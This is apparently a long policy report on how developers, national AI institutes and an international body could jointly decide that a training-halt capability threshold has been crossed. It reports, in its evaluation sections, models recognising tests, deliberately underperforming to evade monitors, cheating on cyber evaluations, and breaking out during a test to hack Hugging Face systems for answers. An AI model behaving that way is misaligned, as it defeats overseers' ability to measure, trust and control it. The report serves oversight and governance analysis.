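# How AI developers, national safety institutes and an international body could jointly decide that an AI halt trigger has been reached

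## Three layers that can find a capability threshold crossed

An AI halt trigger is a condition in an agreement between states. Once an authorized body finds that the condition has been met, the developer must stop training the model. No such agreement is in force. Some designs have three layers: the developer tests the model, a government body tests it again, and an international body, which does not exist yet, rules on their findings.

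Training a model means running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months on a very large body of data, while software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A frontier training run aims to match or beat the most capable existing models, so what counts as frontier changes as models improve. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mostly Chinese contributors, defines frontier AI by what systems can do and sets no fixed size or amount of computing.

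A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set in advance in a company policy or a treaty, that calls for action. A common example is the ability to give serious help with building a biological weapon. Developers set these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on what they will do at each one. When a model crosses a threshold, the company may guard the model's weights more closely or block dangerous answers, and continue training. A threshold becomes part of a halt trigger only when an agreement requires a halt once it is crossed.

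### Why someone has to declare the condition met

Some halt conditions would take very little judgement to apply. Most treaty proposals regulate by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these proposals and found regulatory thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses the top figure to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A developer can estimate training compute before a run starts, and an inspector with the chip records can recalculate it. People disagree about whether compute used in later rounds of training should count, but a treaty could settle that with a definition.

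Compute is only a rough guide to ability, though. More of it tends to produce more capable models, but better algorithms keep lowering the amount a given ability requires. Many proposals therefore use a compute threshold as a first filter, to choose which models to examine more closely.

The closer look consists of tests, and their results are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording the prompts can change a model's score significantly. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to guide a non-expert through making a weapon. Righetti wants more conclusive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's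 help. The UK's institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe.

Somebody has to decide whether a set of scores means that a capability threshold has been crossed. If an agreement does not say who, each party will decide for itself, and a company halfway through an expensive training run and a rival government are likely to read an ambiguous score differently. The formal conclusion that a threshold has or has not been crossed is called a trigger finding. It can go wrong as a miss, when nobody finds a crossing that has happened, or as a false alarm, when the finding reports one that has not.

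When a test result is ambiguous, whether training continues depends on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, so training would continue. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, so training would stop.

### One model's way up the chain

Suppose a company is training a model called Tern. It is headquartered in one country, the home state, and rents a data centre in another, the host state. Both states have signed an agreement that makes serious help with biological weapons a trigger. Tern's planned compute is above the filter, so the company must test the model at set intervals during the run.

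Two months in, company staff save a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, and test it. Tern does very well on written questions about virology. The staff then run a more realistic test, in which people without laboratory training plan a series of harmless procedures comparable to the dangerous ones. Half the people have Tern's help, and they do much better than the rest. A senior official compares the results with the wording of the threshold and signs a trigger finding that Tern has crossed it.

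The company now makes a referral, passing its finding and the evidence to the next layer, the national institute. The referral includes the scores, the checkpoint's identity, and a record of how staff ran the tests: the prompts, the tools Tern could use, and the number of attempts it had. The company also has to give the institute some way to use the checkpoint, because otherwise the institute can only check paperwork. The company will probably withhold the weights and most of what it knows about how it trained the model.

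The national institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs its own tests, some of which may draw on classified weapons knowledge that no company has. It then makes its own trigger finding, which may differ from the company's, and refers the case to the international body. The file it sends contains both findings, the evidence for each and an account of any disagreement. It leaves out what the state regards as secret and what the company has persuaded the state to protect, so the international body will often have less information than the company or the institute.

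A panel at the international body reads the file, questions both parties and perhaps asks another country's institute to repeat a test. It rules that the threshold has been crossed. Treaties bind states, so the ruling goes to the home state and the host state. The home state orders the company to stop, and the host state can act against the data centre if the company does not. The company ends the run and locks away the checkpoint, and an inspector confirms that the chips have stopped working on Tern.

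These steps follow when the developer reports that the threshold has been crossed. If the company had signed a finding of "not crossed", the case would have stopped there, unless the agreement also required developers to refer negative findings or let the institute request the file on its own initiative. Without at least one of those rules, nobody outside the company could correct its failure to detect a crossing.

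### What each layer has and lacks

The developer has the model, the people who built it and the records of the run. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. But the developer also loses computing time in a halt, and perhaps its lead over competitors. That can bias its testing even if everyone involved is honest, because the developer makes dozens of small choices about how hard to push a model and when to call a result noise.

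A national institute can speak with public authority and does not lose revenue when a run stops. Its main weakness is that it can test only what the company lets it use. It may also lack money and expertise. The World Internet Conference report compared 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. An institute's government may also want a national company to stay ahead, which would make the institute less neutral than it appears to people in that country.

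*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. This would narrow the access gap. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and says it has begun working with such evaluators. The same access would also serve evaluators at the company level of a treaty system, although the essay does not propose this and rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

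The international body would add credibility with rival governments. Beijing has little reason to trust an American agency's finding that an American model is below the threshold, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese finding. If both governments had agreed to the body, neither could dismiss its findings as the other's. However, the body would not have a model to test itself, and it may never get one. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. They also see no incentive for the United States to constrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. They judge that existing international institutions lack both enforcement power and technical capacity.

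IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from a series of meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, proposed a similar chain. It asked developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems would not cross agreed red lines. It also proposed early-warning thresholds below those lines, and suggested that once a system passed one, a state could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case before training continued. An international body would coordinate the domestic authorities, set standards, and ensure that states adopted minimum measures, including tripwires. The statement does not give that body the power to rule on a particular model, which a halt trigger needs. Scholefield and colleagues go further and would let an international network of institutes pause development.

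### What exists in December 2026

The bottom layer, the AI developers, is the most developed. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report testing for at least some dangerous capabilities and refer to them in their risk policies. In September 2026 six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Only the company itself can use its risk policy to stop a run.

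National institutes or similar bodies exist in the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and elsewhere. The American one has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It still had that name in July 2026, when *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported its director's resignation. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026). That order presumably explains why, by October, the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

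The centre's condition matters because several leading developers are American and it would be the second layer for their models. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its test reports, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the story fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. In June a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Other countries would have less reason to trust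 a finding from an institute whose existence depends on the administration of the day.

The institutes have a network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025). Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network makes no rulings.

During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two main rivals, agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the agreement, and the White House text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observe in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The hotline might not cover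 a high score in a company's test of an unreleased model, because such a score might not count as an incident.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 comes closest to addressing a halt. In the text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promised "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training. Signatories also accepted oversight by national authorities in general terms and agreed to work towards common evaluation methods, but the Call leaves shutdown to the developers and gives no outside body the power to order one. The Dutch text lists nine governments, among them the UK, France and Japan, and nine companies. A day after the signing, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google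 or Meta. The signatories also set no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, 2026), so they have no common threshold that a model could be found to have crossed.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). An international layer would build on these baselines and methods. But the call isn't binding, and its political prospects are poor. When the Council discussed AI in September, the United States rejected international controls, while China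 called for shared governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

None of these arrangements lets anyone order a developer to halt. Any power a government has to stop a run on its territory comes from its own law.

An agreement combining the three layers would first have to specify which one has final authority, the power to make a trigger finding that no other layer can overturn. Rivals who distrust each other's agencies would naturally choose the international body, but it knows less about the model than the other two layers do.

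The agreement would also need a way to settle disagreements between Tern's developer and its national institute, or between two institutes. Part of this is the standard of review, the rule for how closely a higher body re-examines a lower body's finding. Before a dispute arises, states can also use accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that an evaluator is competent to do certain tests, and mutual recognition, in which they agree to accept each other's results without repeating the work.

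Tern continues training while its file is under review, so it may be much more capable by the day of the ruling than it was at the checkpoint being assessed. A provisional halt, a temporary stop that the company adopts or a national authority orders before the international body rules, would prevent that. But it would also let a lower layer impose much of the burden of a halt based on a finding that the international body might later reject.

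## How a developer decides that its model has crossed a threshold

The official who signed Tern's trigger finding has real counterparts at the leading AI companies, which already decide whether each model has crossed a capability threshold. The bottom layer of an agreement would have to build on these companies' procedures. The procedures differ in who decides and in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

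### From the written threshold to the decision

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls the lower one CB-1 and the higher one CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a project would need if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Because the comparison is always with 2023 models, a series of small improvements can add up to a crossing.

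Anthropic's staff choose the tests for each model and use whatever evidence they have gathered to argue whether it has crossed a threshold. The policy doesn't list tests or pass marks. Anthropic originally specified tests in advance but stopped in October 2024, arguing that fixed tests could miss new risks and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors. For a model that only its own staff use, it must publish an analysis within 30 days only if the model greatly raises the risk from automated AI research or from misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Crossing a biology threshold would not by itself require a published analysis of such a model. A halt trigger is supposed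 to work before release, so an agreement would have to tie testing and reporting to the training run.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the internal criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. Both bodies have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers are already creating.

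Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The framework has two levels for each type of risk, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development.

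The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes an additional, lower "alert threshold" on the company's tests, set to warn that a model may reach the real threshold before the next round of testing. Company councils then review a response plan. Of the three companies, Anthropic is the clearest about which individuals decide. A national institute with questions about a finding would want to know who they are.

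### "Crossed" and "cannot rule it out"

OpenAI reached two different conclusions about one model, Astra, in August and September 2026. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had expert opinion and a few days of internal test results. It tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new rules.

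Twenty-five days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that it had seen the answers during training, so they built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary account on a hardened operating system to full control of the machine.

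This is strong evidence, but the threshold refers to "many" systems, and the published examples are a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI does not say in either announcement which person or committee judged that these were enough.

Concluding that a model has crossed a threshold requires different evidence from concluding that it hasn't. A few successful attacks can be strong evidence that the model has a dangerous ability. To rule that ability out, testers have to be confident that nobody with better prompts, better tools or more patience would get the model to succeed. A developer can therefore spend weeks unable to reach either conclusion while the model keeps improving.

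An agreement that recognises only "crossed" and "not crossed" would force the developer to pick one even when the evidence is unclear. If unclear cases count as "not crossed", training continues and others might never hear about the doubt. If they count as "crossed", which is close to what Miotti and Wasil want, the run stops on the first worrying result. A middle course would make "cannot rule it out" a formal conclusion that requires the developer to refer the case at once and the national institute to test the model by a deadline.

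Companies may become less willing to admit doubt, whichever rule the agreement adopts. When OpenAI admitted doubt in August, the result was some delay and a lot of security work. OpenAI would have found it harder to publish that admission if doing so could have ended the training run.

Anthropic's rules on unclear cases have become looser. From October 2024 it required a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, so missing evidence counted against the model. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in a notice of 10 February that this case was becoming hard to make for automated AI research. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but only by relying on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new policy commits the company to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold,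 but has no explicit rule for unclear evidence.

### The biology decisions of autumn 2026

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, the lower biology threshold. The same month, it also treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, but judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). In November, it found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either.

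Testers can check for CB-1 fairly directly, with a trial on novices like the one Tern's developer ran. Nobody should run the equivalent trial for CB-2, because it would have a well-funded team design a new pandemic weapon. Evidence on CB-2 is therefore indirect, and the finding depends on whether experts think the model's work could replace that of a very rare specialist. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic cites tests by METR, an independent evaluation group, to support its finding on automated AI research, but it cites no outside test for the biology finding.

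The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. This is a serious problem for a halt trigger, because if ability can jump between rounds of testing, a developer could honestly report "not crossed" in one round and be well past the threshold by the next. Mowshowitz was much harsher about the card's treatment of another risk, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

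Test results also depend on which version of a model the testers use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic ran its threshold tests on Mythos, which is the right choice because a low score from Fable might only show that the safeguards had blocked the answers.

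At present, a finding that a model had crossed CB-2 would change little. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It also recommends that the whole industry adopt much tighter security at that point, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but it will not commit to doing so alone. Under a halt trigger, the same two officers would be judging the same uncertain evidence, but their finding could halt the entire training run.

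### Reasons to doubt a company's own finding

One of those officers is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Internal checks can help, but most companies have promised few of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The study covers only what companies had put in writing, and Anthropic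 has since rewritten its framework.

Anthropic writes in its policy that third parties, rather than developers themselves, should ideally decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It revised CB-2 in May, a little over three months before it found that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it, and revised the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July. The July version specifies that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress is steady or slowing because of other factors. Anthropic gives plausible reasons for the changes, saying that the new CB-2 describes the danger better and that the research threshold has been hard to put into practice. It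 also publishes a log of its changes. There is no sign that the new wording altered the result for Mythos 5.1, but outsiders cannot check unless Anthropic also reports how the model would have fared under the old wording. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, also propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds, and the board approves them.

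The February rewrite drew the most criticism. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. OpenAI is changing its framework too. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after its first statement on Astra, describes changes that would add safeguards. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine does little if the company can amend the framework first. The states party to a halt agreement would therefore have to control the wording of the threshold.

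A more technical weakness is that models increasingly recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, so the figure does not transfer directly to tests of biological skill. A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily underperform, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection when staff pushed it to evade their monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

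The possibility that a model is deliberately underperforming undermines Righetti's argument about failed tests, because a failure is reassuring only if the model was trying. A model cannot fake a working exploit, so deliberate underperformance would cause tests to miss capabilities the model has, but would hardly ever cause false alarms. A national institute that receives a finding of "not crossed" should therefore ask what the developer did to rule out deliberate underperformance.

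### What the national institute would need from the company

The institute would have to compare findings from several companies, which is difficult when each organises its evidence differently. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure for audit reports, covering scope, conclusions, reasoning and how much confidence the audit supports. They also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse when these no longer hold. For Tern, the finding would apply only to one checkpoint with one set of tools, and would lapse after a certain amount of further training.

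In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company says it is still working towards a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe.

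The developer should also keep the raw results: every prompt and answer, the failed attempts, and the tools the model had. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the effect was probably small, but someone who saw only the final scores could not have found the omission or judged how much it mattered.

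Near-crossings are harder to put into a rule. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a safety margin between the tested model and the threshold, expressed as a sixfold increase in effective compute. The company dropped it in 2024 because nobody could predict confidently how much ability a given increase would add. A duty to report could instead depend on the developer's own conclusions, so that a developer would have to make a referral if it concluded "cannot rule it out" or "not crossed, with some uncertainty". Anthropic volunteered the second phrase about Mythos 5.1, but another company might have left it out. An alert threshold like Google DeepMind's would be harder to avoid, as long as the agreement set it. It would also resemble the early-warning thresholds in the IDAIS statement.

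All of this still depends on the company reporting honestly, though the White House Accord adds some checks. According to Mascellino, it calls for controls that monitor capabilities during training and a separate internal team to check that those controls work. The outside auditor also assesses whether the controls work, which is a different task from deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

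Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, come closer to what a halt agreement needs. Amodei wants legislation to include them. In November OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Embedded evaluators can see which tests staff ran and which results they left out of the report, but may still miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, of which only the highest can rule out significant deception, and they considered that level infeasible in January 2026.

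Companies now host embedded evaluators voluntarily and could end these arrangements. Under a halt agreement, the evaluators would need a right to stay, access to checkpoints during training, and permission to send the national institute their own conclusion when it differs from the company's.

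## How government institutes test models and report what they find

Today, a government institute that wanted to check a company's finding would have to ask the company for the model. Neither the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) nor its American counterpart, CAISI, has a legal right to companies' models, and both countries test these models mainly just before release.

### The UK institute

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to an early report by the institute, companies agreed at the summit to let governments test their models before release. That promise has no legal force. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill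 and that only legislation could change this.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He said the institute already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Because no law requires this, each company can decide how early to share a model and how long the institute may use it.

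Developers usually give institutes a model that is close to finished. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of its publications, lists tests of a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute can also test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without asking the developer. In 2026 it found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. But a halt can't contain a model once its developer has published the weights.

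By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Its original plan prioritized chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The institute has since added tests of whether models can copy themselves, break out of a sealed test environment or sabotage safety research. It argued in 2024 that state testers can draw on national security expertise that others lack.

The institute's own research also shows how much a result depends on the set-up. Testers usually cap the computing power that an AI agent may use on a task, and the institute found that raising the cap changes the ability they measure. An institute with little computing power could therefore fail to detect that a model has crossed a threshold. Cheating could cause a false alarm if a model earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all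 of its cyber evaluations.

In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute named the public, policymakers and its partners as the audience for its results, none of whom has to act on them. The institute publishes many of its findings, but it has no power to stop a release or a training run and does not appear to want that power. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

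### CAISSI and the National Security Agency

CAISSI is a division of the US Commerce Department, and its testing has always been voluntary. Under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News. The Trump administration at first dropped AI security reviews as too burdensome, but reconsidered after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. The centre then began a new round of voluntary evaluations. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that outsiders did not know what standards the centre would apply, and that the administration was also considering mandatory reviews of all new models.

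In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave a central role to a different agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains the procedure. National security officials build a classified set of tests for cyber ability. The NSA's director sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to such a model before they give it to "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access.

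This is the closest the US comes to a government finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold. However, it covers only cyber ability and leads to early access for the government rather than a halt. Mingyan Liu, who wrote the Federation's paper, objects that one official both writes the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu would leave the final decision with the agencies but bring in federally funded research centres as assessors, because they do not depend on developers' money.

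A halt agreement would have to specify which American agency makes the national finding. The NSA has the classified knowledge, while CAISSI has worked with foreign testers and published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July 2026. The Chinese government would presumably trust a finding from the NSA, an intelligence agency, even less than one from CAISSI.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not release the document or the metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Keeping individual test questions secret is reasonable because a published test can end up in a model's training data, but that doesn't justify withholding the start date or the general method.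 Other governments could hardly agree to a shared threshold without knowing how the United States measures it.

Congress began asking in August why CAISSI had stopped publishing its test reports, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November. Its account of informal reporting to a White House office comes from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information of a more formal plan, in which three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months before.

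The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his council of science advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result, but if the centre doesn't publish, outsiders can't find out whether someone did. The centre's leaders are also in a weak position to resist pressure, because the administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the current acting director also runs the centre's parent institute. An agreement could reduce the problem by requiring the referral to include the testers' own signed and dated conclusion, alongside whatever the government adds.

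### Washington closes and reopens British access

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

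Washington explained that it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

The request fitted a wider change. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a repost of a CNBC story, reports that in July the administration had begun to dictate which companies and other bodies could have early access to the latest American models, a choice developers used to make themselves. In the same story, a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

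On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision on the UK institute. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the news the next day, when neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had commented. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the newspaper reports of the decision and of its reversal, so the interruption may have been longer. Access seems to have resumed, because the institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

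Seventeen days is a short time, and the United Kingdom is one of America's closest allies. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists both countries among the ten members of the network of institutes. China is not a member. If alliance and membership did not protect British access, a Chinese institute could expect very little from a general promise of cooperation.

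A system that relies on several institutes examining the same model to confirm a finding or settle a disagreement therefore needs to give them a firm right of access. Otherwise the home state's institute may be the only one with evidence, and its government can decide when anyone else gets to check. The American worry about security is serious, though. A model that is very good at finding software flaws may expose weaknesses in the home state's own networks, and a foreign government with early access could find them too. An agreement might address that worry by giving the home state a head start of a fixed number of days. After that, every institute named in the agreement should receive the identical checkpoint with the same safeguards switched off, since institutes might otherwise disagree only because they tested different versions.

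### Why a test before release comes too late

Testing a finished model can prevent its release, but not the training that gave it its abilities. By then a thief could copy the weights, and the company's own staff may have been using the model for weeks. The UK institute wrote in October 2026 that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A few months before, OpenAI had disclosed that during a cyber evaluation its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of answers to the test.

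To judge whether a halt trigger has been reached, the institutes would have to test checkpoints during the training run. The developer would save a checkpoint after every fixed amount of training compute and register its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would change if anyone altered them. The institute could then use the hash to confirm that it had the right version. It would also need somewhere secure to run the tests, probably on the developer's own machines, because any copy of the weights taken off-site would need guarding too.

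A checkpoint from the middle of a training run can be awkward to test because, early in training, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives and is poor at following instructions or using tools. It needs some further training before anyone can judge how much it could help someone building a weapon. If the institute skips that step, it will probably underestimate the model and fail to notice that it has crossed the threshold. The developer's engineers could do this training while the institute watches, or the agreement could prescribe a standard procedure. A standard procedure would make results easier to compare across companies but would reveal less of what each model can do.

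Time is the harder constraint. Suppose Tern's developer saves a checkpoint every ten days and a full round of government tests takes 30 days. By the time the institute has its first result, the company has three newer checkpoints. One answer is to run short automated tests on every checkpoint and begin the full round only when the scores approach an alert threshold. The UK institute has released a tool, optstop, that would save some time by ending a test once the estimate is precise enough, but trials with human volunteers would still be slow.

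The British debate is still about testing before deployment, which the legislation that Narayan declined to rule out would cover. According to eWeek, such a law would also have to specify whether it applies to the base model alone or to an agent with tools, credentials and network access. A rule on checkpoints would have to specify the same thing, because a model can do much more with tools than without them.

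### When the test itself causes an incident

Dangerous-capability tests are themselves risky, as the UK institute learned in July 2026. Its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a security challenge. To measure the most the models could do, they gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

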